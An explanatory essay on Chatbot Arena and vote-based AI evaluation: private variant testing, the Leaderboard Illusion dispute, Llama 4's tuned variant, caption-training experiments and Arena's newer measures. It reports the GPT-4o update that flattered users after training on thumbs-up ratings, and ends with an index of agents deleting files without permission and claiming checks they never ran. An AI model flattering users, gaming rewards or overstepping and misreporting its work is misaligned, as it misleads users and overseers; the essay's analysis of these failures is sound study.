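Even a product meant only to please needs evidence that the votes reflect enjoyment in normal use. Few people talk to two chatbots at once, and a joke or mannerism that wins a 15-minute comparison may become tiresome within a week. To claim that users prefer a companion chatbot, a developer would need to ask them again after they had used it for longer, and also count those who had stopped using it.

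## What happens when developers optimise for the votes

A ranking by votes can be accurate for today's models and still be a poor target for building the next one. Suppose ten chatbots answer medical questions, and the more accurate ones also write longer answers. Voters who can't check the facts choose the longer answer, so their ranking matches the ranking by accuracy, but only because length and accuracy go together. A developer then makes 20 versions of one chatbot that differ only in how long their answers are. All 20 are equally accurate, but the one with the longest answers gets the most votes and overtakes a more accurate rival.

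This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. One can split a model's score into

score = quality + appeal unrelated to quality + luck.

A developer who tests many variants and keeps the highest scorer tends to get more of all three. Training on votes raises quality and appeal in whatever mixture the voters favour. Training against a reward model can also exploit the model's mistakes, which grow as the outputs become less like those that model was trained on.

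### Private testing on Arena

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the scores and release only the model they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this selection. It combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find out which developers were doing this, the researchers collected battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misreport their origin. The study's lead authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

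Private testing can inflate a score even if every variant is equally good, because the winner's curse applies to variants as it does to captions. With *M* equal variants, the best one will on average score too high by

excess = *k* × standard error,

where *k* is the average of the largest of *M* draws from a standard bell curve. For a model near its opponents in strength, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes.

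| Equal variants tested | *k* | Excess at 1,000 votes each | Excess at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the excess at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two calculations agree well. The table assumes no ties. If a third of votes were ties, its last figure would fall from 14 to about 12.

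LMArena adds that the excess fades as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 11 points from 3,000 votes shrinks to 6.6 after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the excess at once. Arena can do this. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

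Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment on the live site, entering two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from that noise.

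### Luck, taste and improvement

The larger disagreement is about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score found. The paper gives the gain as roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one place and roughly 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much spread the researchers assumed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that argues Arena's side, adds that the simulation mixes up real differences between variants with sampling error, and that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

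Suppose 27 variants differ in how much voters truly like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and sampling error adds a standard deviation of 6. On average, the top scorer will be about 42 points above the family's mean. About 38 of those points are real and would appear again in fresh votes, and only 3 or 4 are luck.

A spread of that size is plausible. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had each done better on different internal tests, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real.

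LMArena concludes that any sizeable boost must come from substantial improvements to the model. This follows only if anything voters like counts as an improvement. New voters share the old voters' taste for length or flattery, so a gain in appeal will hold up in fresh votes as reliably as a gain in quality. LMArena's correction removes the effect of luck on the score, which was the smallest part of the problem.

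The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. LMArena points out that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test under them. It also points out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab testing privately in the months they watched, and suspect that many developers didn't know they could. Even if everyone can test privately, a company with dozens of candidate models benefits more than a university with one. How much selection helped Llama 4 is unknown because neither Meta nor LMArena has published the scores of the 27 variants.

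### Who gets the data

Arena's battles also give developers training data, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These shares depend heavily on how often the site shows each model. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles in a day, while no model from the smaller developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

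LMArena and the study appear to disagree about these shares mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objects that the study puts open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure is 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, which release more than their weights. The study's shares for open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open models (8.9%) add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's count.

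To estimate what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model on the same amount of text, changing only how much of it came from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

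| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, where the model learned the peculiarities of Arena rather than a general skill. LMArena answers that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard.

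ArenaHard's rankings have tracked Arena's closely, so at least some of the gain on ArenaHard probably carried over to Arena. Training a model to answer people's questions is unlikely to improve its multiple-choice score, so a flat MMLU result is weak evidence of overfitting. A better test would use open-ended questions from people who don't visit Arena. If the model improved as much on those, it would have learned to be more helpful in general.

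Arena's prompts repeat, which makes it easier to prepare a model narrowly for them. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model. In its announcement, Meta cited an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second, and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". The downloadable model was a different version. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with all types of custom variants.

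In a response reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to tighten its rules and added the downloadable version to the site. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

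Visitors did prefer the experimental version. But Meta advertised a downloadable model with that version's score, and it had tuned the experimental version to please voters. A rule that the ranked and released models must be identical can prevent only the first problem. Because both versions shared a name and a base, the gap between 2nd and 32nd gives a rough idea of how far tuning for voters can move a model in the rankings, although nobody outside Meta knows exactly how the two differed.

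### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains what went wrong. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results.

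The buttons and the trial both measured users' approval, so the trial could not catch a model that had learned to win approval the wrong way. In HUMAINE, Prolific estimated that the more flattering of two evenly matched answers has a 53% chance of winning, which suggests how a slight bias in single judgements can matter once training repeatedly reinforces it. OpenAI's explanation is its own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment. It changed several things at once and did not publish a version trained without the buttons for comparison.

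### Training a model on caption ratings

The steps are easier to separate in a small experiment on the caption contest. Zhang and colleagues tried four methods to make Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, write funnier captions.

- *Imitation* trained the model on captions that readers had submitted.
- *Selection by reward model* left the original model unchanged, had it write many captions and kept those that a reward model scored highest. The reward model had learned from pairs of captions with different reader ratings.
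- *RLHF* trained the model to write captions that the same reward model scored highly.
- *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trained the model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model.

Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. GPT models compared each group of ten with ten human captions from the middle of the readers' ranking. One judge chose the funnier group as a whole, and another picked the best caption from each group and compared those two.

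| Version | Wins as a whole group | Wins with its best caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Original model, with selection by reward model | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Imitation | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% |

Selecting captions with a reward model improved the groups on average but made their best captions slightly worse. The selected captions were also more alike. A reward model would produce this pattern if it scored mildly amusing captions above those that some readers love and others hate, because it would discard the occasional brilliant caption along with the failures.

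The fall from 12.6% to 10.4% amounts to about two cartoons, and the ten-point rise for whole groups to about nine, which is too few to be sure of either change. The two columns also come from different judges. No people rated these captions, so the experiment used ratings from the contest's readers to train the models and the opinions of GPT models to test them.

RLHF carries an extra risk because it changes what the model writes. The training maximises, roughly,

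reward model's score − β × distance from the starting model,

where β sets the penalty for drifting away. Suppose the human captions in the training pairs run from five to twenty words, and the shorter one usually wins. A reward model may learn that shorter is always better and give its highest score to a caption of one word, which it has never seen anyone rate. Selection finds such a caption only if the original model happens to write it. RLHF teaches the model to write it every time.

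Zhang and colleagues suspect that their reward model failed on unfamiliar captions, because RLHF raised its scores but the trained model won no more often than the original. But they started RLHF from the imitation model, which had won only 14.3% of the group comparisons. RLHF raised that win rate by about ten points, as much as selection gained over the original. So RLHF probably did improve the captions, and the evidence that the reward model failed is weaker than the comparison with the original model suggests.

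DPO fits their explanation better. It learned only from captions that people had written and rated, and its best captions won 30.2% of the time, up from 8.2% after imitation. That rise is too large to be due to chance. These models are all old and small now, so the results are useful for comparing the methods but are weak evidence of how funny current models are.

Training on preferences can raise a model's place on a leaderboard when there is enough data. In October 2026, Arena (2026) reported that the image generator FLUX.2-dev reached second place on its live image leaderboard after training on 5 million votes from its own site, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. Visitors to that site supplied both the training and test votes, so the result shows that the training matched their taste.

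A month later, Arena described a different reward, in which an AI agent operates the application a model built and judges whether it works. Training on this reward alone raised one model's Arena score by 50 points. This increase is better evidence of quality because the training did not optimise for votes.

### A reward model that stands in for voters

In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, a reward-model ranking that takes prompts from live battles, has a new model answer them and casts artificial votes. Arena trained one version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking correlated at above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time.

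Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist candidates from a large pool, but AutoEval's accuracy is least certain for this use, because Arena measured the 0.98 on models that, as far as it reports, nobody had chosen by their AutoEval scores. A developer who screens 1,000 variants will tend to pick one that AutoEval overrates, for the same reason that the best of 27 equal variants scores too high. More artificial votes won't correct this, because they would repeat the reward model's error. Arena replaces the AutoEval score once enough human votes arrive, which will correct the overrating but not any tastes that AutoEval learned from the voters themselves.

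### What Arena changed and what it sells

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant tested, to cap the number of variants a developer can test privately at once, for example at three, and to list the models it retires. They had found 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing, while its public list of retired models contained 47.

Arena has accepted some of this. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it now keeps a public list of retired models and marks a score as preliminary if its votes predate the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't define "enough". In its reply to the study, LMArena had promised 2,000 new votes, but only where a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The policy also addresses what happened with Llama 4 by requiring a developer who wants a score at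 launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests to help improve their models. If Arena published just the number of variants tested before each launch, readers could at least use a table like the one above to estimate how much luck contributed to a score.

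Arena also now earns its money from the companies it ranks. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, sells model developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how the site's visitors respond to their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than triple the December figure. Customers pay according to use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes the revenue as a sign that Arena has built a durable business around its mission, and tells users that their votes help keep the platform free and independent.

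When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every public model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. There is no published evidence that paying customers get better scores. Payment is more likely to affect scores indirectly. A company that buys a detailed account of what voters reward can use it to fix its model's weaknesses or to make the model more appealing. Either change will raise its leaderboard score.

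### Measures that do not rest on votes

Arena has begun to publish rankings that use other evidence. In July 2026 it added factual accuracy, which it says voters may miss because checking claims is slow. Arena takes a random sample of battles, extracts the claims that someone could check on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average wins the battle on accuracy. Arena then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result by minimising, in essence,

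(1 − *w*) × misfit to the votes + *w* × misfit to the accuracy results.

The weight *w* is 25% by default, but the adjustment applies only if visitors switch it on. In the first 2 million claims, the two signals had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as *w* increased, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. This is good evidence from Arena's own data that votes are a poor guide to accuracy, though it doesn't show that optimising for votes made any model less accurate.

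Accuracy alone would also be a bad target. An answer with no checkable claims never loses on accuracy, so the easiest way to win would be to avoid making any. Keeping votes in the formula discourages this, because people dislike evasive answers.

Arena launched its leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, in June 2026. It replaced pairwise votes with five signals from real sessions. Three still came from users' reactions: whether they marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. The other two were how quickly the agent recovered from command-line errors and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist. Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so differences between users shouldn't favour any model for long.

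Arena soon had to revise these signals. The correction score covered only what happened after a user objected, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. The command-line score had the same flaw. According to Arena's changelog, it rewrote both scores in the autumn to give models credit for avoiding errors. In November Arena retired the signal for calls to nonexistent tools because leading models now rarely make that mistake, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Arena's updates. That left command-line reliability as the only one of the original five signals that doesn't depend on how users react.

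In October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which measures conduct that a satisfied user could easily miss. It compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and counts failures such as acting without permission or presenting unfinished work as complete. Arena reports that newer models do better, but even the best ones sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran. A user who believed such a claim might well have pressed the approve button.
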